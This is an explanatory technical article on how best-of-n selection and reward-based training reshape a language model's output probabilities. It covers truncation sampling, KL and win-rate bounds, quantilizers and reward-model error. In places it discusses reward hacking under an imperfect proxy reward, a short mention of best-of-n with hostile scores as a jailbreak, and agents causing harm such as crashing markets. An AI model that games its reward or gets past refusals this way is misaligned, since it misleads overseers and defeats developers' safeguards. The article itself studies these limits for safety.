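# Can selecting among a language model's outputs steer it beyond what it would generate?

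## Generators, selectors and what "beyond the distribution" can mean

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible continuation. Chatbots and coding tools usually draw their replies at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A simple way to get better answers is therefore to draw several and keep the best. The part that proposes the answers is the generator (papers also call it the base model, the base policy or the reference policy). Whatever scores the proposals and picks one is the selector. A selector can be a person, a majority vote, a test suite that runs each proposed piece of code, or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how good an output is, usually based on human preferences.

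Selecting among outputs does not change the generator, and a selector can only return something the generator has already produced. Whether selection can still reach outputs that the generator would not have reached by itself depends on what "would not have reached" means, and that depends on how a language model spreads probability over outputs.

### How a language model gives every output a probability

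Language models handle text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. At each step the model reads the text so far and computes one real number per token, the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{token } i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

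The program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a marker for the end of the output or reaches a length limit. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to get text out of language models, call this ancestral sampling. They note that it is equivalent to drawing the whole output $y$ in one go, given the prompt $x$, with probability

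$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each token in a 200-token output has a probability of one half, the whole output has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Almost every particular output is that improbable, even an ordinary one, so steering usually depends on the probability of a behaviour ("replies in French", "solves the equation") rather than of one exact string. A behaviour's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that show it.

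The exponential function is positive for every finite input, so a language model with finite logits and no further restriction gives every token a probability above zero at every step. Because a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite output the generation rules permit also has a probability above zero. The set of outputs with probability above zero is the generator's support. In exact arithmetic, the support of an unrestricted language model therefore contains every proof short enough to fit the length limit, whether correct or incorrect.

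Training also encourages this, so it isn't just a quirk of the formula. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out that the training penalty for a word that occurs is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without bound as that probability nears zero. A model therefore does better on unseen text if it leaves a little probability on every word. They describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a small share of a nearly uniform one, which they acknowledge is an idealisation.

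### Truncation, which does set probabilities to zero

That thin layer causes trouble when a program samples long texts. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave incoherent text. The paper attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together turn up too often. If the tail holds only 1% of the probability at each step, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one token from it.

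The usual solution is truncation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, sets the probability of all others to exactly zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies with the context. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts roughly a dozen such rules in use. All but two of those it lists sort the vocabulary by probability and drop everything below some cutoff. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proves that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution that the model imitates.

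An output keeps a probability above zero only if every one of its tokens survives the cut at its own step. With top-k sampling at k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,000, one token in a thousand survives each step, so one in $10^{60}$ of all possible 20-token strings remains. Nearly all of the removed strings are gibberish, but some are sensible. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2's large version gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, and Hewitt and colleagues observe that top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then removes every other continuation. The model can no longer produce a document that opens with the name of any other Donald, though such documents are sensible and, taken together, not very rare. More generally, top-p at that setting can remove a word that had a 4% chance.

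The support therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings. With the same weights, it can include everything or very little. Temperature, another common setting, works differently. The program divides all the logits by a number $t$ before the softmax. Any $t$ above zero changes the sizes of the probabilities but keeps them all positive. A $t$ below 1 favours the probable tokens further, and as $t$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the program takes the most probable token each time.

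### Best-of-n

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n. The generator draws n outputs independently for one prompt, the selector scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is a case of reranking, the reordering of a list of candidates by an outside score. According to Welleck and colleagues, researchers first developed reranking for parsing sentences and recognising speech. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues drew several summaries from one model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did the same in *WebGPT* with up to 64 web-researched answers per question. People preferred the best of 64 to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time.

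Best-of-n requires no training and no access to the generator's internals, only the ability to call it n times. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it as a Monte Carlo search (a search by random trial) for a high-scoring output, and warn that a larger n can make the results worse if the scores are flawed.

Best-of-n returns one of its candidates unaltered. Some related systems can return text that was not among the candidates, for instance by asking a model to merge several drafts. These systems include a second generator, so what follows does not apply to them.

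Anyone who calls a best-of-n system sees only the output it returns, so the system as a whole has a probability distribution of its own. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it down exactly for the case in which no two outputs tie. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The system returns $y$ when all n samples score no higher than $y$ and not all of them score lower, so

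$$p_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

$F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ differ by the generator's probability of $y$. If that probability is zero, $p_n(y)$ is also zero for every n, whatever scores the selector assigns. If it is positive, $p_n(y)$ can be much larger than the generator's probability, but at most n times as large.

### Three meanings of "beyond"

The claim that selection cannot take a system beyond its generator may refer to outputs outside the support, outputs inside the support that are too rare to meet in ordinary use, or behaviour that is far from typical. A coin with a 51% chance of heads shows how different these are. Welleck and colleagues use it to explain why a language model's most probable output is often strange. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. But there are about $10^{29}$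 sequences of that mixed kind and only one with all heads, so in practice a person who flips the coin sees something close to an even mix.

Now treat the coin as a generator, and let a selector keep whichever run of 100 flips has the most heads. A single run typically has 46 to 56 of them. The best of 1,000 runs has about 67, which is far from typical, and the selector obtains it routinely. A run of 100 heads is in the support too, but its probability is about $6 \times 10^{-30}$, and no selector will ever see one. A run in which the coin shows a third face is outside the support altogether. (Greedy decoding applied to this coin gives 100 heads every time, after which no selector can obtain a single tail. Sampling settings can matter more than selection.)

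For outputs outside the support, the claim is a theorem, and the formula above proves it for best-of-n. The claim is nearly vacuous for a generator without truncation, because every permitted string is in the support. It becomes substantive with a truncation rule, which may exclude even a sensible sentence.

The claim can be false for outputs that are merely rare, and how false it is depends on how rare they are. "Ordinary use" can also mean very different numbers of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero chance of drawing out a behaviour that the developers do not want, even queries that the model nearly always refuses.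 A behaviour absent from every test may therefore still be within the model's support. Wu and colleagues set a boundary using "empirical support", which they define as the questions on which at least one success appears within a stated number of samples, n. Questions whose chance of success is far below 1/n are seldom included.

The purpose of a selector is to move a system away from the generator's typical behaviour. Removing an unwanted behaviour can take very few samples. Suppose the behaviour appears in half of a generator's outputs, and the selector always scores those outputs below the rest. The system then returns one only if all n samples show the behaviour, which at n = 16 happens once in 65,536 times. Even a behaviour present in 90% of outputs falls to about 0.1% at n = 64. Bringing out a rare behaviour takes many more samples.

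### A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000

Take a behaviour that appears in one output in a thousand, and a selector that always scores it above everything else. Someone who asks the generator a hundred questions will probably never come across it. With best-of-n, the system returns the behaviour whenever at least one of the n samples shows it. All n samples miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of getting it is

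$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.001, this comes to 1.6% at n = 16, about sixteen times the generator's own rate but still rare. It rises to 63% at n = 1,000 and 99.995% at n = 10,000. At that point, a user is likely to see only a behaviour that the generator rarely produces, even though the generator wrote every output the system returns by itself.

For small p, it takes about 0.7/p samples to have an even chance of seeing the behaviour and about 3/p to have a 95% chance, which here means about 700 and 3,000. Sampling becomes impractical when p is much smaller. If the behaviour has a probability of $10^{-12}$, a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about once in three years. A selector that looks through a million samples for one prompt has about one chance in a million of finding it, and a 95% chance would take three trillion samples. If the probability is exactly zero,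 no number of samples is enough. For anyone paying for the samples, $10^{-12}$ is effectively the same as zero, even though the output is inside the support only when its probability is above zero.

The sampling settings also affect how often a behaviour appears. Suppose the behaviour depends on a single choice between two tokens, one with probability 0.999 and the other with 0.001. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so the rare token's probability drops to about one in a million. An even chance of seeing it then requires about 700,000 samples instead of 700. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes the rare token entirely.

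People who control a selector often do not control those settings. Welleck and colleagues point out that companies selling access to a language model increasingly withhold the next-token probabilities and run the sampling themselves, leaving customers only a few parameters to set. A customer then chooses the scores and pays for n, but may be unable to tell a very rare output from an impossible one. The practical question is what someone who controls only the selector can make the whole system do. The 1-in-1,000 example answers this for a case where the selector never misjudges an output, the behaviour's probability is known and there is a single round of selection. Real systems seldom meet the first two conditions.

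## How far one round of selection can change a generator's probabilities

Some limits on a single round of selection hold for any scores, even from a selector that makes mistakes, because they depend only on how the generator produces the n samples.

### The best-of-n distribution, step by step

Beirami and colleagues prove the best-of-n formula by replacing sampling from the generator with picking random points on a line. They assume that no two outputs tie in score and that a prompt has finitely many possible outputs. They arrange the outputs between 0 and 1 from lowest to highest score and give each a segment as long as its probability under the generator. The segment for an output $y$ then runs from $F^-(y)$, the total probability of outputs that score lower, to $F(y)$, which also includes the probability of $y$. A uniformly random point between 0 and 1 falls in that segment with probability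 $F(y)-F^-(y)$, which is the generator's probability of $y$. Picking a point and taking the output whose segment contains it is therefore equivalent to sampling from the generator.

Best-of-n picks n points. Scores rise from left to right, so the winning output is the one under the rightmost point. The rightmost point lies at or below a position $v$ only if all n points do, which happens with probability $v^n$. The chance that it lands in the segment for $y$ is therefore

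$$p_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

One of the paper's examples has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. At n = 2, the formula changes these to 9%, 72% and 19%. At n = 4, they are about 1%, 65% and 34%, and at n = 16 the best output has 81% and the middle one 19%. The middle output's probability rises at first and then falls, because it is selected over the worst output but not when the best one is among the samples.

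If the worst output has a probability of 0.3 on each draw, selecting the best of 16 samples still returns it with probability $0.3^{16}$, or about four in a billion. Selection can't add outputs to the generator's support, the set of outputs it could already produce, or remove them at any finite n, because all n samples might be the same bad output.

When outputs are long, each segment is so short that its two ends nearly coincide. The formula then reduces to the generator's probability times a factor that depends only on where the output ranks:

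$$p_n(y) \approx n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,p(y)$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the density of best-of-n relative to the generator. At n = 16, the top-ranked outputs become 16 times as likely, while an output at the median becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. Outputs that score above the 83rd percentile gain probability, and the rest lose it.

### No behaviour becomes more than n times as likely

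The factor $n\,F(y)^{n-1}$ is at most $n$. Selection also can't multiply the probability of a whole behaviour by more than $n$, and showing this doesn't require the formula. Suppose the generator shows a behaviour with probability $p$. The system can return an output with that behaviour only if at least one of the $n$ samples has it. The chance of that is at most the sum of the samples' separate chances (the union bound), which is $np$.

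This argument never mentions the scores. The selector could be a coin toss or a person trying to do damage, and ties make no difference. It doesn't mention independence either. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, state the result in this wider form. As long as each of k samples, taken alone, follows the generator's distribution, the chance $P(k)$ that at least one of them solves a given problem satisfies

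$$P(k) \le \min\{1,\, kp\}$$

however the samples depend on one another. Independent samples fall short of this ceiling because some of them duplicate each other's successes. The shortfall is greatest at k = 1/p, where independent sampling succeeds about 63% of the time and the ceiling is 100%.

Their sampler closes most of that gap, and it also uses a line from 0 to 1. Here each text has a segment as long as its probability, and the segments are arranged token by token instead of by score. The program places k evenly spaced points on the line, shifts them all by the same random amount (points that pass the end wrap around to the start) and returns the text whose segment each point lands in. Each point on its own is still uniformly random, so each text is an exact sample from the model, but the points can't bunch together. Li and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku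 and one-dimensional pattern puzzles, using models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. The sampler matched the pass@k of independent sampling (the chance that at least one of k samples is correct) with 25 to 47% fewer samples and came close to the ceiling. The outputs were short, at most 280 tokens, and Li and colleagues leave long chains of reasoning to later work.

So drawing the samples more cleverly gains little, because the upper bound on the chance of seeing a behaviour is never more than about 1.6 times what independent sampling achieves. For a behaviour with probability $p$, an even chance of seeing it takes at least $0.5/p$ samples under any such scheme, compared with about $0.7/p$ independent samples. If $p$ is $10^{-12}$, that is still at least 500 billion samples. The bound no longer applies if the sampling distribution changes, for example through a new prompt, a different temperature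 or a selector that intervenes during generation.

The cap of $np$ doesn't limit common behaviours, because $np$ soon exceeds 1. But if the samples are independent, selection can raise a behaviour's probability from $p$ to at most $1-(1-p)^n$. The largest possible rise is 25 percentage points at n = 2, from 50% to 75%, and 78 points at n = 16, from 17% to 95%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same figures as a bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

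### KL divergence

Researchers usually describe how far a system has moved from its generator with a single number, the KL divergence. For best-of-n it is

$$D(p_n \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_n(y) \log \frac{p_n(y)}{p(y)}$$

This quantity is the average, over the outputs that the system returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the system ever returns an output to which the generator gives zero probability. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits; a nat is about 1.44 bits.

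Since no output becomes more than n times as likely, the average logarithm can't exceed $\log n$. It is in fact about one nat lower, because the returned output is seldom at the very top of the ranking. At position $v$ on the line the ratio is $nv^{n-1}$, and the density of the rightmost of n random points at $v$ is also $nv^{n-1}$, so the average is

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

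This comes to 1.84 nats at n = 16, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 12.8 at n = 1,000,000. Taking a thousand times as many samples adds only about 6.9 nats.

Papers from the 2020 summarization work onwards treated this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and a generator with two equally likely outputs shows why. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are that output, which has probability $2^{-n}$. By n = 16, the probability of the better output has risen from one half to almost 1, so it has almost no room left to rise. The KL divergence therefore levels off at $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with n. The integral assumes a continuous ranking, where there is always a slightly better output to find, but this generator has only two outputs.

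If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the expression is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. A typical 200-token reply has a probability of around $10^{-60}$, so the error is negligible for long replies at any practical n. It can be significant for short replies. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?", the expression was already clearly too high at around n = 20. They also constructed a generator with five outputs, in which the best one has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the other four share the rest equally. Its KL divergence levels off near $\log 4$ (1.4 nats), then climbs towards 9.2 nats once n reaches about 10,000 and the best output starts to appear. A steady KL divergence can therefore mean either that selection has found the generator's best output or that n is still too small for that output to appear.

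The original proof requires distinct scores and finitely many outputs. Mroueh extends the bound to tied scores and infinite sets of outputs, and shows that it becomes an equality when each output has its own score and the scores are continuously distributed. Mroueh also bounds several other measures of distance. One of these bounds implies that the average of $p_n(y)/p(y)$ over the outputs that best-of-n returns, known as a coverage coefficient, is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$.

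### How much information a choice supplies

In bits, the simple bound $\log n$ becomes $\log_2 n$, which is the number of bits needed to record which of the n candidates the selector chose. This is 4 bits for 16 candidates, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. Once the candidates exist, the selector affects the output only through this choice, so at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information can pass from the selector to the output, however much it knows and however long it spends on each candidate.

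The probability of a behaviour translates into the same units. To make a 1-in-1,000 behaviour nearly certain takes about 10 bits, and a behaviour with a probability of $10^{-12}$ takes about 40. One exact 200-token text, in which each token had a probability of one half, takes 200 bits. A million samples would supply 20 of those, and the generator would have to lean towards the text strongly enough to make up the other 180. Each additional bit doubles the number of samples. (The selector gets a fresh $\log_2 n$ bits for every prompt, so these limits apply to one answer and not to a whole conversation.)

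### Win rates and average scores

None of this measures how much better the selected outputs are. One measure is the win rate, the chance that an output from the system scores higher than an unselected output from the generator, with ties counting as half. Best-of-n can't exceed a win rate of $n/(n+1)$. Each comparison uses $n + 1$ outputs from the generator, $n$ for best-of-n to choose from and one as its opponent. If no scores tie, each output is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n loses only when the opponent is the best. Ties lower the win rate. In the example with two equally likely outputs, it never exceeds 75%, because half of the opponents have the top score and the system can at best tie with them.

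The best of 64 outputs, as ranked by a selector, can outscore a new unselected output at most 98.5% of the time. People preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its unselected ones only 68% of the time. The 98.5% limit applies to the selector's own scores, and people often disagreed with those.

The win rate doesn't measure the size of a win, so it is already close to its maximum at n = 64. The average score has no such ceiling, but it rises slowly. Mroueh bounds this rise for generators whose scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any distribution at a KL divergence of $D$ from such a generator has an average score at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ above the generator's. For example, the coin with a 51% chance of heads, scored by the number of heads in 100 flips, has an average of 51 and a $\sigma$ of 5. The best of 1,000 runs has about 67 heads,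 and the bound is 68. With a million runs, the bound is 76.

| n | Bits in the choice | KL bound (nats) | Largest rise in a behaviour's probability | Highest win rate | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 25 points | 66.7% | 0.6σ above average |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 78 points | 94.1% | 1.9σ |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 92 points | 98.5% | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.91 | 99 points | 99.9% | 3.4σ |
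| 1,000,000 | 20 | 12.8 | almost 100 points | 99.9999% | 5.1σ |

No algorithm can beat the last column at the same KL divergence, because Mroueh's bound covers every distribution at that divergence. Only a generator whose scores have heavier tails can. Selection can improve more on a generator that is usually mediocre and very occasionally brilliant than on one that is reliably good.

### Training for a reward instead of selecting for it

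Companies more often use a reward model to train the generator than to select among its outputs. A common method adjusts the model to earn a high reward and charges it a penalty for moving away from where it started. It looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $p$ is the generator and $\beta$ sets the price per nat. This problem has an exact solution. Define

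$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is greatest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, where the divergence is zero. The ideal result of this kind of training is therefore the generator's probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so $\pi^*$ has the same support as the generator and, like best-of-n, only reweights its outputs.

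The weights can be much larger, though. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the largest factor is $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta$ = 0.1. At that setting, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to 96% if it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Best-of-n would need about 3,100 samples per answer to do the same. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.03 allows a factor of more than $10^{14}$, and in theory this requires no extra resources. A training run may not get near such an optimum, because it has to learn from outputs that the generator almost never writes.

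Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared best-of-n with the distribution that has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the generator. That optimal distribution multiplies each output's probability by $e^{cF(y)}$, where $F(y)$ is the output's rank rather than its raw reward and the constant $c$ sets the KL divergence. Best-of-n, which multiplies by $nF(y)^{n-1}$, has a win rate within one percentage point of the optimum at every n. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum about 67.6%.

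This result assumes continuous scores, a selector that ranks outputs correctly, and win rate as the goal. Best-of-n uses only the rank of each output, so someone who would accept many slightly worse answers in exchange for a few outstanding ones should weight by raw reward instead. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that, among methods that can only draw samples and score them, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate but suboptimal for expected reward.

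Two systems at the same KL divergence can also behave quite differently. Gui and colleagues saw large differences in response length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. A worse problem, for anyone worried about rare disasters, is that KL divergence can stay small even when a very unlikely output becomes far more likely. Suppose a system produces some output 1% of the time when the generator's probability for it was $10^{-12}$, and otherwise behaves just like the generator. That output has become ten billion times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, barely more than for best-of-2, because it takes the logarithm of that ratio and then weights it by 1%. A limit on KL divergence therefore permits changes that best-of-n rules out, since best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely.

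### Quantilizers: the cap as a safety guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, based a proposal for safer AI agents on a cap of this kind. She presented it at a workshop in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The proposal is for agents whose utility function, which specifies numerically what they should achieve, leaves out something their operators care about. For instance, an agent told to make money on the stock market might crash the market in the process. An agent that searches for the action with the highest utility is especially likely to find such a harmful action.

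Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. An action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero (at the boundary the agent may keep only part of an action's probability). Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. No action's probability has grown by more than $1/q$, so

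$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where $D$ is the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's. Sampling from the top 10% multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. The operators don't need to know what the harm is or be able to measure it. They only need reason to believe that the base distribution seldom causes it.

The quantilizer also achieves the most expected utility possible under this guarantee. If the inequality has to hold for every conceivable harm, including one that only a single action causes, then no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely. Within that limit, an agent maximizes expected utility by making the best actions $1/q$ times as likely and dropping the others.

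MIRI's summary also replies to an old objection that an agent with modest aims might meet its target by building a second agent without modest aims. If the base distribution gives building such an agent a very low probability, the cap limits how much selection can raise that probability, as it does for any other act.

A quantilizer is easy to run with a language model as the base distribution. One way is to keep sampling until an output scores above a fixed threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction $w$ of the generator's outputs clear the threshold, this is a quantilizer with $q = w$. It needs $1/w$ samples on average and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$. Unlike best-of-n, it gives outputs below the threshold zero probability. With an average of 16 samples, rewind-and-repeat wins 96.9% of comparisons with the unselected generator, at a KL divergence of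 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 wins at most 94.1%, at 1.84 nats. At that same divergence, rewind-and-repeat wins 92%.

Another way is to draw N outputs and return one at random from the m that score highest. By the union bound argument, this can make a behaviour at most N/m times as likely. Picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 outputs can therefore make a behaviour at most 10 times as likely, compared with up to 1,000 times for best-of-1,000. In exchange, the returned output scores lower on average.

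Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple control tasks and games, using a flawed score and a few hundred to a few thousand recorded demonstrations for each. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the flawed score scored high but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better than it did. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 did clearly better on a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The weaker results may be partly because Carey's agents used small neural networks to imitate the top demonstrations, which only approximates a true quantilizer.

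The guarantee limits harm but does not protect benefits. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions each do 1,000 units of good and the other half each do 1,000 units of harm, none of which the score measures. The base distribution then does no net harm on average. If the harmful half happens to score higher, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.5 does 1,000 units of harm every time. The guarantee still holds, because expected harm has only doubled, from 500 to 1,000, but the good that used to balance it is gone. Carey proves that quantilizers have no performance guarantee without an upper limit on the value that the score can miss, and MIRI's summary reports the same weakness for cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

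A cap also gives little protection if the harm is already common. If 2% of a generator's outputs contain some flaw and the selector wrongly ranks those outputs highest, best-of-64 returns a flawed output about 73% of the time. The cap of 64 times 2% is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A large n has the same effect on rarer harms, since a million samples will include a one-in-a-million output more often than not. The selection may even be designed to favor harmful outputs. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with hostile scores is an effective way to jailbreak a model, that is, to get it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

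Repeated use weakens the guarantee when harm comes from a combination of outputs. If each answer does its harm separately, the total harm over a million answers still grows by a factor of at most n, as it does for one answer. But ten harmless messages may together amount to instructions for a crime, or ten ordinary trades may together move a market. If a selector picks the best of 16 at each of ten steps, each output can become at most 16 times as likely, but a particular combination can become $16^{10}$ times as likely, or about a trillion. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the original guarantee, the system would have to treat all ten steps as one output and apply a single cap to the whole sequence.

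## What theory says when the selector's scores are partly wrong

The limits on a single round of selection hold for any scores, but whether the selected outputs are good depends on how closely the scores follow the quality people want. This quality is the true reward, $r^*(y)$, and the score the selector uses in its place is the proxy reward, $\hat r(y)$. For a maths problem, the true reward might be 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else, and the proxy reward might be a reward model's estimate of that. Selecting for the proxy reward usually raises the true reward at first. If selection goes too far, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this fall overoptimization, or reward hacking.

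### How a small average error does large damage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error on one prompt:

$$\varepsilon^2 = E_{y \sim p}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

The average runs over outputs from the generator $p$, so common outputs dominate it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model is right about every output except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is 1/10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, which looks excellent. If no good output gets a perfect score, best-of-16 returns a worthless output 0.16% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 9.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. The reward model hasn't changed, but a larger sample is more likely to include an output it misjudges.

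Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with the line from 0 to 1 on which outputs stand in order of score. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at position $u$. The rightmost of n random points has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the average true reward of best-of-n is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

At n = 64, about half of the returned outputs come from the top 1% of the ranking. $V_n$ can fall as n grows only if $Q$ falls over some stretch of the ranking, meaning that outputs with higher scores there are worse on average. Changing $Q$ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking provably changes $V_n$ by at most $n\delta$ when rewards run from 0 to 1. A defect confined to the top 1 in 100,000 therefore makes almost no difference to best-of-100 but can decide the result of best-of-1,000,000. For the same reason, a test with a few hundred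 samples per prompt can't establish that a larger n is safe.

### The coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues ask how well any method could do if it can only draw outputs from the generator and look up their probabilities and proxy rewards. They compare the method with a target distribution $\pi^*$, an imagined system with a high true reward. The method's loss, which they call regret, is the difference between the two average true rewards. How hard the target is to match depends on its coverage coefficient:

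$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

C is the average, over the target's outputs, of how many times as likely each output is under the target as under the generator. If 1% of a generator's answers are correct and the target is the same generator restricted to those answers, each correct answer becomes 100 times as likely, so C is 100.

Their first theorem sets a lower bound. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest the generator allows, there are a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ and a target with a coverage coefficient of at most C for which the loss is at least

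$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$$

The square root arises because errors can be concentrated on some of the outputs. A reward model can be wrong by $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on a fraction 1/C of the outputs and right about all the others, and its mean squared error will still be $\varepsilon^2$. If the target favours the outputs that the model underrates, the method cannot identify them. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the reward model makes the same errors in scoring them.

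With C = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the lower bound is only 0.025. For a behaviour that appears in one output in 10,000, C is 10,000 and the bound rises to 0.25, a quarter of the maximum reward. Only about 7,000 samples are needed for an even chance of drawing that behaviour, and many people could generate that many. To keep the bound from rising as the wanted behaviour gets rarer, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to the square root of the behaviour's probability. This is a worst case, and many reward models will do better on many prompts. The bound is zero when $\varepsilon$ is zero, as with a checker that is never wrong.

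### Too few samples or too many

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring a constant factor, it is

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$$

The term with C accounts for the chance that none of the n samples is as good as the target's outputs, and it falls as n grows. The term with $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ accounts for errors in the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score's average error over the outputs of any system with coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi\varepsilon^2}$. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the model, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

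With C = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the two parts come to:

| n | Loss from too few samples | Loss from errors in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 1,285 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

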